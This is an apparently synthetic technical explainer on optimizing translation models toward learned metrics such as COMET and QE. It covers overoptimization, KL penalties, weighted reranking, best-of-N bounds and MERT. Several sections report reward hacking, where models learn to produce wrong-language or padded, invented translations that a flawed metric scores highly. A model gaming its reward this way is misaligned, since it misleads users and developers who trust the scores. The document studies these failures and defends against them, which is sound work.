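# Keeping Model Likelihood or a KL Penalty When Optimizing Toward Learned Text Metrics

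## Learned metrics and what happens when only the score counts

A modern machine translation system is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence. Developers train it mainly by raising the probability of existing human translations. Since 2020 they have also had learned metrics such as COMET and BLEURT, which are separate neural networks trained on human ratings to score the quality of a translation. Researchers built these metrics to compare translation systems.

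Developers can use a score that tracks human judgment to improve machine translation. They can generate several translations of each sentence and keep the one with the best score, which is called reranking, or train the translation model itself to produce high-scoring text. Both methods work up to a point, after which the score keeps rising while quality by other measures falls. This failure is known as overoptimization. A common safeguard is to keep the translation model's own probability in the objective, so that a high score alone cannot make the objective favor a text the model would almost never have written.

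### Probability, sampling and beam search

A translation model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole translation y of a source sentence x is the product of these step probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

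Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers add the natural logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The sum is the log-probability, measured in nats. If the three tokens of a short translation have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the translation has probability 0.1 and log-probability −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30 nats. No token has a probability above 1, so padding a translation with extra tokens can never raise its log-probability and nearly always lowers it.

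Beam search and sampling are two ways to turn these numbers into a translation. Beam search looks for a highly probable translation. It keeps a few partial translations, say four, extends each with the possible next tokens, keeps the four extensions with the highest log-probability, and repeats until the sentences are complete. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so eight runs usually give several different translations. The temperature setting controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.85, the probabilities of two tokens change from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.84 and 0.16.

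Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also begins with a set of samples, but it uses a metric to compare each candidate with the other samples as if they were human translations. It chooses the candidate with the highest average similarity.

Training on a metric shifts the model's probabilities, and KL divergence measures how far they have moved. The comparison is with the starting model, a frozen copy from before the metric training. Writing π for the trained model and π₀ for the starting model,

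KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) × log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. Take a sentence with only two possible translations, a correct one to which the starting model gives probability 0.9 and a padded one at 0.1. Suppose training moves the model to 0.5 for each. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats. Had training put all the probability on the padded version, the figure would be ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. Putting it all on the correct version costs only ln(1/0.9) = 0.11.

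The KL divergence depends heavily on the starting probability. If the padded translation had begun at 0.001, moving to an even split would have produced a divergence of 2.76 nats, more than five times as much as before. Dropping an unlikely output adds little to the penalty, but taking up one that the starting model hardly ever produced adds a lot, which is useful when the concern is strange text.

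### How metrics learn from human ratings

Most of the ratings come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where people judge the output of competing systems. In one protocol, direct assessment, a rater gives the whole translation a number from 0 to 100. In another, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts mark each error with its type and severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score, generally −1 for a minor error and −5 for a major one. A translation with one major and two minor errors scores −7.

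*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) describes how several current metrics use these data. COMET-22 is built on a multilingual language model. It converts the source sentence, the translation and a human translation used as a reference into lists of numbers, then predicts a single score from them. Its developers fine-tuned it to match direct assessments, using WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019 and one other rated collection. BLEURT uses the translation and the reference but not the source.

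Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation against the source text alone, without a reference translation. COMETKiwi, a QE model from 2022, was trained on the same ratings as COMET-22. QE is attractive as a training metric because it works with any sentence in the source language, even one nobody has translated. It also avoids inheriting the mistakes in human translations, which are common. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) found annotated errors in 19% to 87% of reference segments, depending on the language pair, across the WMT MQM campaigns of 2022 to 2024.

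The ratings mostly lack very bad or bizarre text, because competing systems tend to be good. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025) point out in *MSLC25* that developers typically test new metrics at WMT only on high-quality systems. A metric can therefore agree well with human raters on ordinary translations and still give an odd score to a blank line or a fluent sentence in the wrong language. This may hardly matter in everyday evaluation, where such outputs are rare, but training on the score can make them common.

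### Training on the score alone

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, used a QE score as the whole objective. Each round of their method, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), begins with 1,024 source sentences. The translation model samples eight translations of each at a temperature of 0.85, the QE model scores them, and the translation model then trains on the highest-scoring one as though it were a correct human translation. The updated model generates the candidates for the next round. After ordinary training on translated sentence pairs, NLLB-200-1.3B, a multilingual translation model, went through 20 rounds, and LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, went through 10.

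The translation model's probabilities determine which eight candidates this loop generates but play no part in choosing among them. A candidate that the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing wins if its score is slightly higher than the others', and no term in the objective compares the result with the starting model.

In one example from the study, the source was a Chinese line about drinking whisky, and the correct English translation was "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:". COMET-QE-DA, a 2021 QE model trained on direct assessments, gave this translation 2.84. It gave 5.60 to a version that added five pieces of advice about responsible drinking, none of them in the source, and 4.58 to a translation into German instead of English. RAFT uses only the order of the scores, so both bad outputs would have ranked above the correct one.

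*Penalizing Length* (2025) finds that QE scores tend to fall as translations of equal quality get longer, so the whisky case doesn't show that QE models generally score long translations higher. That case is an isolated flaw in one metric, but a few such flaws are enough for the optimization loop to produce bad translations that score well.

Suppose one sample in a hundred comes out in the wrong language, and such a sample always gets the top score. The chance that at least one of eight samples is in the wrong language is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, so nearly 8% of the next training batch would be in the wrong language. If the model then reproduced that share, the following batch would contain 47%, and the one after it 99%. Real fine-tuning changes a model less in each round, and the bad sample does not always win. Still, the error curves in the study follow a similar pattern, in which wrong-language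 outputs and outputs of abnormal length stay uncommon through the early and middle rounds and can then surge.

The damage was worst for NLLB on language pairs with little translated text. He et al. trained one model on four translation directions at once, with COMET-QE-DA as the reward, and scored it on the WMT22 test sets. The "rules" columns show results for a repaired version of the training loop.

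| Direction | COMET, start | COMET, RAFT | COMET, rules | BLEURT, start | BLEURT, RAFT | BLEURT, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 | 64.7 | 77.7 | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 | 70.5 | 83.1 | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| Average | 71.2 | 73.6 | 79.3 | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

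Average COMET rose from 71.2 to 73.6, while average BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4. Judged by average COMET alone, the result would have looked like a modest success. Most of the COMET gain came from Czech-to-Ukrainian translation, where COMET rose 16.5 points and BLEURT fell 13.3.

Other evidence supports BLEURT here. The chrF score, which counts character sequences shared with the reference translation and has no learned component to exploit, fell from 39.5 to 20.7 on average and to about 10 in the three damaged directions. When He and colleagues read the outputs, they found severe wrong-language errors. They suspect that COMET missed much of this because it resembles the COMET-QE model that supplied the reward, and they note that most open metrics are trained on overlapping WMT ratings. BLEURT has flaws too, such as scoring certain stock sentences highly whatever the source, but it was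 useful here because its flaws differ from COMET's.

LLaMA-2 did not collapse when trained with the same loop and reward on the same four directions; its average BLEURT rose from 58.6 to 69.6. BLEURT declined during training in three of the four combinations of model and language group that used COMET-QE-DA. In two of those three, it rose first, so a developer tracking a second metric could have stopped in time. In the third, NLLB on the low-resource pairs, it fell from the start.

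### A repair by rules, and its limits

He and colleagues responded by disqualifying candidates with the two kinds of error they had seen most often. Before choosing a winner, the repaired loop checks each candidate's ratio of translation length to source length and runs a language detector on the translation. A candidate that fails either check receives a reward of minus infinity. The length check is strict. For each language pair, it accepts only the most common half of the ratios in the original training data, so about half of those training translations would fail it.

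On the low-resource NLLB task, the rules raised average COMET to 79.3 and BLEURT to 65.9, both well above the starting model's scores. Human judgments exist only for LLaMA-2 translating between English and Chinese, where professional translators rated the repaired loop's output at least as good as the starting model's in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English. Those percentages include ties, so they are better evidence that the method did little harm than of how much it helped.

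The rules catch only the errors they were written to detect. When He and colleagues switched to another QE model, UniTE-MUP, and trained NLLB on the high-resource pairs, average BLEURT fell from 61.2 to 60.5 even with the length and language checks in place, and they suspect other kinds of errors. Invented content passes both checks if it is a normal length and in the right language. Language detectors are also unreliable for languages with very little text, which are among those where translation models most need improvement.

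The study's QE models date from 2021 and 2022, but newer ones still have trouble with text in the wrong language. In the WMT25 results (Lavie and colleagues), MetricX-25-QE detected disastrous English-to-Serbian translations, where the wrong script was a major problem, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 51%, compared with 86% for a second human annotator. In *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a correction for language-detector confidence improved every QE score tested. Metrics that write out an analysis before scoring can do much better. In *Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025), the largest model gave wrong-language text an average of 8 out of 100, while COMETKiwi gave it 83.

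A penalty based on the model's own probability needs no list of known errors. Each added token in the five pieces of whisky advice would have lowered the output's log-probability, and a German opening should have been improbable under a model trained to produce English. The protection is only partial, because in *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that a model invented content to raise its reward score despite a KL term in the objective. A penalty strong enough to rule out every odd translation would also keep the model close to its starting point, and LLaMA-2 would have lost some of its 11-point gain in BLEURT. Training toward a learned metric therefore requires choosing how much weight to keep on the model's own probability.

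## The shared formula behind weighted reranking and the KL penalty

A developer can keep the starting model's probability in the objective either after training or during it. In weighted reranking, which happens after training, the developer adds lambda times each candidate's metric score to its log-probability under the model and keeps the candidate with the highest total. In reinforcement learning, the model generates translations, the metric scores them, and training raises the probability of those with high scores, while a penalty weighted by beta discourages KL divergence from the starting model. Both methods come from one formula, in which lambda equals 1/beta.

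### Deriving the formula

Take a single source sentence, and write r(y) for the metric score of a translation y. With π and π₀ again standing for the trained and starting models, training with a KL penalty looks for the π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the model's outputs. Writing out the divergence gives

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

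Since r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β), the score can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / ( π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The expression under π(y) is nearly a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution, π*:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

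Z does not depend on π, so training can change only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*. The ideal trained model's probability for each output y is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

A real network may be unable to represent π* exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, by the last equation, among the distributions the network can represent, the one with the highest J is still the one with the smallest KL divergence from π*.

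*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus. Setting the derivative of J to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, shows that at the optimum r(y) − β log [π(y)/π₀(y)] has the same value for every output. A high-scoring translation therefore gains probability until the penalty term offsets its higher score.

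Papers define β in different ways. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) multiplies the divergence by 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. Anyone copying a value from a paper has to check which convention it follows.

### The same formula as a reranking score

Taking the logarithm of π* gives

log π*(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Z is the same for every translation of the sentence, so the most probable output under π* is the one that maximizes the weighted reranking score, log π₀(y) + λ r(y), with λ = 1/β. Faria, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) write the formula this way for machine translation in *QUEST*, with a quality metric as the reward.

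*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) applies the KL-penalized objective to a model that always produces one output y. The model's average score is r(y), and its divergence from the starting model is log(1/π₀(y)), so J equals r(y) + β log π₀(y). Dividing by β gives the reranking score again. The formula also underlies the loss in direct preference optimization (DPO). *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) obtains that loss by solving the formula for r.

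### An example with three candidates

Suppose a sentence has only three possible translations, A, B and C. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the metric scores them 0.80, 0.84 and 0.95. B is actually a little better than A. C is a bad translation that scores highest because of a flaw in the metric.

At a beta of 0.05, the factor exp(r/β) is e¹⁶ for A, e¹⁶·⁸ for B and e¹⁹ for C. Only the ratios matter, so we can divide all three by e¹⁶, which leaves 1, 2.23 and 20.1. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.60, 0.87 and 0.20, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.36, 0.52 and 0.12. The table repeats the calculation for other values of beta.

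| Beta | Lambda | A | B | C | Average score | KL (nats) | Reranking picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.817 | 0 | A |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.824 | 0.04 | A |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.839 | 0.27 | B |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.931 | 3.49 | C |

The average score rises all the way down, including in the last row, where the model produces the bad translation 84% of the time.

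*GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, gives the formula for comparing any two outputs:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ] × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

Two outputs are equally likely when beta equals the difference in their scores divided by the difference in their log-probabilities. As beta falls, B overtakes A at 0.04 / ln(0.60/0.39) = 0.093, and C overtakes B at 0.11 / ln(0.39/0.01) = 0.030. Reranking picks B, the best translation, when beta is between those two values. The range is this wide only because C started out so improbable. If C's starting probability had been 0.10, with A and B sharing the rest in the same proportions, C would have overtaken B at a beta of about 0.087, leaving almost no range in which reranking picks B.

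### Sampling, picking the best, and the size of the pool

A model trained with a KL penalty usually produces text by sampling from something close to π*, whereas reranking keeps only the top-scoring candidate. The difference matters most near a crossover. With beta just above 0.030, reranking still picks B every time, but about 42% of samples from π* would be C, the bad output. As beta falls, C gradually becomes more common in samples, even before it scores high enough for reranking to pick it.

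Picking the single best string also has a disadvantage when the same meaning can be worded in many ways. "I will do it" and "I'll do it" are separate strings with separate probabilities, and Jinnai and colleagues give a similar example. If a good translation has fifty natural wordings, each may have a low probability even though together they account for most of the samples. Sampling will then probably produce one of the fifty, but reranking uses the probability of each wording separately.

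The formula covers every possible string, whereas reranking can choose only from the candidates in its pool. A pool of 50 would contain C about 39% of the time. Otherwise, reranking could not select it at any value of lambda. The same limit applies to good translations. Faria and colleagues cite evidence that many high-quality translations rarely turn up even in very large pools.

Faria and colleagues' own method, QUEST, generates new candidates instead of choosing from a fixed pool. It starts with one sampled translation, cuts it off at a random position and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version according to a rule that, over many steps, yields samples from a chosen target distribution. If the target is π*, the model's probabilities cancel out of the rule, leaving only the change in score divided by beta and a correction for length. However, QUEST's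 main experiments used a target based on the metric score alone, without π₀, and Faria and colleagues made only a preliminary comparison of the two targets.

Soft best-of-n, an approximation that takes less compute, draws a pool of candidates from the starting model and then samples one with weights based on exp(r/β). The weights omit π₀ because translations that are likelier under the starting model already appear more often in the pool. In a simulation with up to 80 draws, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this method reduced the harm from optimizing an imperfect score.

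Evidence on whether sampling beats picking the best candidate is mixed, and most of it comes from tasks other than translation. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports that sampling from π*, without retraining the model, consistently outperformed picking the top-scoring candidate when the reward model was imperfect. But *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) found that, for chatbot replies, sampling with a KL penalty did worse in every comparison than picking the best candidate under the same penalty. The formula doesn't explain that gap, because at the smallest beta tested, 0.0001, the two methods should almost always choose the same reply. It is therefore hard to draw a general lesson about sampling from the result.

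### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior, the result of updating a prior belief with evidence. The prior is the starting model, which represents how plausible each translation is before the metric is applied. The evidence is the factor exp(r/β).

In terms of odds, the starting model favors A over C by 60 to 1. At a beta of 0.05, C's score advantage of 0.15 counts as evidence of e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, in its favor. That leaves odds of 3 to 1 for A, matching the 0.36 and 0.12 in the table. Beta therefore determines how much weight the metric gets. Halving it squares the strength of the evidence to about 400 to 1, enough to put C ahead.

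This reading also explains what goes wrong without a penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that a model trained only to maximize its average score should put all its probability on the highest-scoring string, even if the reward is perfect. They concede that a single best output may be enough in translation, but argue that the full distribution is still worth keeping because it shows how uncertain the model is and because methods such as MBR decoding depend on it.

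Their framework distinguishes between choosing a bad target π* and failing to reach the target in training. Better training fixes only the second problem. In the example, a perfectly trained model at a beta of 0.02 is worse than one that stopped halfway, because the metric gives false evidence about C, which Bayes' rule cannot correct. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as beta.

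### Very small and very large betas

As beta approaches zero, the metric score outweighs the probability, and both methods maximize only the score. Reranking picks the best-scoring candidate in its pool, while training aims for the best-scoring string among all those with nonzero probability under the starting model.

When β is very large, the two methods give different results. In that case exp(r/β) is close to 1 for every output, so sampling from π* amounts to sampling from the starting model. Reranking picks the starting model's most probable string, which can be a terrible translation.

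Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found that a translation model's most probable output can be terrible. They searched for the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. There are too many possible translations to check each one, but every added token lowers the log-probability, so their program could abandon a partial translation once it fell below the best complete one found so far. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 30.3 with ordinary beam search to 2.1 with this exact search. With a larger and better model, the empty string was still the most probable translation for 25.8% of sentences.

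Length is the main cause. Suppose a good 40-token translation has an average probability of 0.75 per token. Its log-probability is 40 × ln 0.75, or −11.5 nats. An empty translation consists of a single end-of-sentence token, and if the model gives that token a probability of 0.0001 at the start, its log-probability is −9.2 nats. The empty translation scores higher even though sampling would produce it only once in 10,000 tries. In Stahlberg and Byrne's data, it scored highest for nearly every source sentence longer than 40 tokens.

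This can happen even when the model is well trained. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida and Goyal, 2023) argues that a small amount of bad training data is enough. If one training pair in 10,000 has a blank translation, a model that learns the data perfectly will produce blanks at that rate. The remaining probability is spread over thousands of good wordings when the sentence is long, so the blank can be more probable than any one of them. The paper also found that various kinds of degenerate most-probable outputs persisted in LLaMA-7B, a much larger language model.

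The 51.8% figure overstates the practical danger for reranking, because a pool of 200 samples would include that one-in-10,000 empty string only 2% of the time. Overly short translations are a more realistic problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne excluded outputs less than a quarter of the source's length, exact search still produced a cluster of translations between 30% and 50% as long as the source.

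### Units and length

Beta has units of metric points per nat. At a beta of 0.05, an extra 0.05 on the metric offsets a one-nat drop in log-probability, which is a factor of 2.7 in probability. If the same metric ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the equivalent beta would be 5, so a beta can't be interpreted without the metric's scale. Adding a constant to every score has no effect because the constant cancels out in Z, but rescaling the scores changes the effective beta. Some reinforcement learning methods, such as GRPO, rescale the rewards within each group of candidates, so the effective beta varies from one sentence to the next.

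The whisky example from the RAFT study shows how much the scale of a metric's scores can matter. COMET-QE-DA scored the German output 1.74 points above the correct English one. At a beta of 0.05, the German output would overtake the correct one unless it started out about 35 nats less probable, a ratio of roughly one to a quadrillion. A beta that looks cautious for scores between 0 and 1 would provide almost no protection here. At a beta of 0.5, a 33-fold difference in starting probability would be enough to keep the correct output ahead.

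Log-probability also scales with the length of a translation, while metric scores do not. Suppose two candidates differ by 0.1 nats per token and beta is 0.05. Over 10 tokens the difference is 1 nat, which a metric advantage of 0.05 can offset. Over 60 tokens it is 6 nats, and offsetting it requires an advantage of 0.30, twice the gap between A and C. The same beta therefore keeps the model much closer to its starting point on long sentences than on short ones.

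Dividing log-probability by length is a common remedy for the bias toward short outputs. On a subset of their test sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne found that it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, close to the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. But the result is no longer the most probable output under π*, and dividing by length weakens the protection against padding. Take a 10-token translation with a log-probability of −5 nats, or −0.50 per token. Adding 40 tokens of fluent, invented advice at −0.30 each lowers the total to −17 nats but raises the average to −0.34, so the padded translation scores higher after normalization.

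When outputs can reasonably be of any length, the summed term may measure little besides length. For the chatbot replies studied by Ichihara and colleagues, the correlation between a reply's probability and its length was between −0.85 and −0.92, depending on the dataset. The correlation between probability and quality, as scored by a separate reward model, was between −0.22 and 0.09. Their best beta for picking a single reply was always 0.0001, the smallest they tried, which suggests dropping the term. Translation is a more favorable case because the source sentence largely fixes the right length, though Faria and colleagues also describe a translation model's probability as a poor guide to quality.

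### How far choosing from a pool can drift

Best-of-N selection is reranking N candidates by the metric alone. It has no KL penalty, yet it can move only a limited distance from the starting model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that

KL(best-of-N ‖ π₀) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

The limit is 1.2 nats for 8 candidates and about 4.3 nats for 200. Reaching 10 nats would take around 60,000.

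This is because reranking can select only from outputs the starting model has already written. An output with a probability of one in a million has at most an 8-in-a-million chance of appearing among 8 candidates, however high its score. Selecting from N candidates can multiply an output's probability by at most N, which raises its log probability by log N nats. The bound is almost 1 nat lower than log N because only the highest-scoring outputs gain the full factor of N.

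Earlier papers often treated the formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues show that the true value can be much lower. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most choose the better output every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing as the number of candidates increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the pool rarely contains duplicates, as with long sentences. The proof assumes independent samples from the starting model, so it does not cover candidates from beam search. For samples drawn at a reduced temperature, the bound applies to the divergence from the sharpened distribution.

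This built-in limit helps explain why adding a probability term to best-of-N often achieves little. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions about the model, best-of-N comes close to the KL-penalized optimum for long outputs. N then plays the role of beta, and a larger N corresponds to a weaker penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) suggests that a KL-regularized version barely improved on plain best-of-N because best-of-N is already effectively regularized unless N grows exponentially. Jinnai and colleagues also found only a marginal gain from the KL term.

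Limiting drift does not limit harm, though. In the three-candidate example, choosing the best of 8 would return C 7.7% of the time. Choosing the best of 200 would return it 87% of the time, at a divergence of only 3.7 nats. Jinnai and colleagues saw quality decline beyond 32 candidates, where the bound on divergence is just 2.5 nats, when they had trained the reward model on little data. The damage can be worse if the metric's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme overestimates are not especially rare.

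The bound also covers only one round of selection. RAFT repeats its best-of-8 selection on each newly trained model. If the model learned to reproduce the winners perfectly, two rounds would amount to choosing the best of 64 from the starting model, and 20 rounds to choosing the best of 8²⁰. The limit would rise from 1.2 nats to about 41. Real training is far less efficient than that, but nothing in the loop limits the total divergence from the starting model. A KL penalty does, because it measures divergence from that same frozen model in every round.

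## Reranking translations by model probability and quality estimates

Reranking applies the shared formula without further training the translation model. A developer needs a pool of candidate translations, a few scores for each candidate, and weights for summing the scores. Researchers disagree about whether log-probability should be one of those scores, because the model assigns low probability to many good translations.

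### From candidates to a final choice

The translation model first generates the candidates. Beam search produces probable translations that tend to resemble one another, while sampling produces more varied ones. Nucleus sampling is a compromise that draws each token from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 0.6, which excludes very unlikely tokens.

The developer then computes several numbers, or features, for each candidate. One may be the log-probability and another a QE score. COMET can't be a feature, because a new sentence has no reference translation. The reranker adds up the features with weights:

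total(y) = w₁ f₁(y) + w₂ f₂(y) + … + w_K f_K(y)

With two features, the weighted reranking score is a translation's log-probability plus lambda times its quality estimation (QE) score. Developers correct log-probability for length by either dividing it by the number of tokens or adding a length penalty with its own weight.

The developer tunes the weights on a development set of sentences that have reference translations. COMET or BLEU can score the translations the reranker selects, and the developer searches for the weights that give the best score. The weights then stay fixed, and for each new sentence the system outputs the candidate with the highest total.

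Nowakowski, Pałka and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Mickiewicz University at WMT 2022*, describe a full system of this kind for Czech and Ukrainian. An ensemble of four models produced 200 candidates per sentence by beam search, and a model that translates several sentences at once added 50 more. The reranker combined the ensemble's log-probability with three QE scores, using weights fitted to COMET, and kept 50 of the 250 candidates. MBR decoding with COMET was then used to choose the final translation. For translation into Czech, COMET rose from 0.907 to 0.987 while BLEU fell from 26.4 to 25.4. Because COMET was used both to fit the weights and to choose the final translation, its rise is weak evidence of better translations.

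### Minimum error rate training

The usual method for fitting the weights is minimum error rate training (MERT), which Och (2003) introduced in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*. Ordinary gradient methods don't work here because the metric score changes in steps. Most small changes to a weight leave every selected translation the same, so the score stays constant until a different translation is selected. MERT adjusts one weight at a time and finds exactly where all the steps occur.

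*Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (Macherey, Och and colleagues, 2008) explains the search geometrically. With every other weight fixed, a candidate's total score plotted against one feature's weight is a straight line. The slope is the candidate's value for that feature, and the height at zero comes from the other features. The reranker selects the candidate whose line is highest at a given weight, so the selection can change only where two lines cross at the top.

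Suppose the development set has two sentences with three candidates each. Log-probability has a weight of 1, and the developer wants to set lambda, the weight on the QE score.

| Sentence | Candidate | Log-probability | QE score | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 | B | −6 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 1 | C | −15 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 2 | D | −5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | E | −8 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
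| 2 | F | −14 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

In the first sentence, B overtakes A when lambda reaches 2/0.10 = 20, and C overtakes B at 9/0.10 = 90. In the second, E overtakes D at 30 and F overtakes E at 60. Together, these four crossing points divide the values of lambda into five intervals, and the selected translations stay the same within each one.

| Lambda | Selected | Average COMET |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | A and D | 0.750 |
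| 20 to 30 | B and D | 0.790 |
| 30 to 60 | B and E | 0.865 |
| 60 to 90 | B and F | 0.850 |
| Above 90 | C and F | 0.610 |

MERT would set lambda between 30 and 60, which corresponds to a beta between about 0.017 and 0.033. It then searches the next weight the same way, and keeps cycling through the weights until changing any single one no longer helps. Each search takes little compute because the main step is sorting the lines by slope.

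The search is exact for one weight but can still get stuck where only changing several weights at once would improve the score. Cer, Jurafsky and Manning (2008) compared three search strategies in *Regularization and Search for Minimum Error Rate Training* and found that a new one with a random element gained 0.98 and 0.61 BLEU points on two test sets. In older statistical translation systems, the weights also affected which candidates the system generated, so developers had to translate the development set again after each round. A reranker for a neural model can use the same pool of candidates throughout.

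MERT selects the weights that score best on the metric, so the metric's flaws affect its choice. If COMET had given the bad candidate C a score of 0.96, MERT would have selected the interval above 90. Rare disasters are also a problem because MERT optimizes only the average score. Suppose a higher lambda raises the scores of 999 translations by 0.001 each but ruins one, lowering its score by 0.5. The total still rises by about 0.5, so MERT would select the higher lambda.

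### Random search and noisy-channel reranking

With only a few weights, a developer can simply try many random settings. Tran, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *Facebook AI's WMT21 News Translation Task Submission*, did this for noisy-channel reranking, which combines three model probabilities:

log p(y | x) + a log p(x | y) + b log p(y)

The first term is the ordinary log-probability of the translation. The second comes from a model that translates in the opposite direction, and is high when the source sentence would be a likely translation of the candidate. The third comes from a language model trained on target-language text. Tran and colleagues drew 1,000 random settings of a, b and a length penalty, all between 0 and 2, and kept the setting that did best on validation data.

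A thousand trials cover three numbers reasonably well, about as densely as a grid with ten values for each. They would cover very little of the space for the 23 features in *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2020), where even two values per weight would give more than 8 million combinations. Those features came from 11 forward translation models, 10 reverse ones and two language models, and Freitag and colleagues fitted the weights with MERT.

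One version of the system was built for high BLEU against ordinary reference translations, and the other for high BLEU against references that linguists had reworded as much as possible. The first version scored 45.0 BLEU on the ordinary references and the second 39.8, but human raters scored the second higher, at 4.72 versus 4.27 on a scale from 0 to 6. The reranking weights explain only part of this difference, because the first version also generated its candidates with four models together, while the second used one.

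Fitting so many weights risked overfitting. In the second version, reranking raised BLEU against the reworded translations from 13.8 to 14.7 on the 1,500 development sentences but only from 13.6 to 13.7 on the test set.

### Adding log-probability to a trained reranker

To find out what log-probability contributes, a researcher can compare the same reranker with and without it. Vassertail and Levy (2022) report such a comparison in *A Simple Baseline for Beam Search Reranking*. They fine-tuned a copy of the translation model to predict a candidate's BLEU score from the source sentence and the candidate. With R standing for the predicted score on a scale from 0 to 1 and |y| for the number of tokens, their mixed score is

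(1 − α) × log p(y | x) / |y| + α × log R(x, y)

At an α of 0.5, an increase in predicted BLEU from 0.40 to 0.44 offsets a drop in log-probability of ln 1.1, or about 0.095 nats, per token, which is 1.9 nats over 20 tokens. Because the formula uses the logarithm of R, a candidate with a predicted score close to zero will almost never rank first.

For every sentence, the reranker chose among five candidates from beam search. The last column shows the BLEU score from always choosing the best of the five.

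| Direction | Log-probability per token | Reranker | Both | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 28.23 | 28.51 | 28.69 | 32.93 |
| English to Arabic | 14.56 | 14.71 | 14.75 | 17.71 |
| English to Russian | 17.92 | 17.91 | 18.09 | 21.25 |
| Romanian to English | 33.48 | 33.96 | 34.06 | 37.50 |

Adding log-probability to the reranker raised BLEU by 0.04 to 0.18 points. Vassertail and Levy tried weights (α) from 0.1 to 0.9 on development data but reported test results only for the best one, so their data do not show how quality changes with the weight. The mixed score also needed less training data than the reranker alone to beat the baseline, which suggests that log-probability helps more when the other score is unreliable.

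The two columns differ only in the log-probability term, so the comparison isolates that term's effect. But the term could help only a little, because beam search had already selected five highly probable candidates, and the pool contained few of the strange outputs that log-probability might have excluded. The reranker also predicted BLEU rather than a learned metric.

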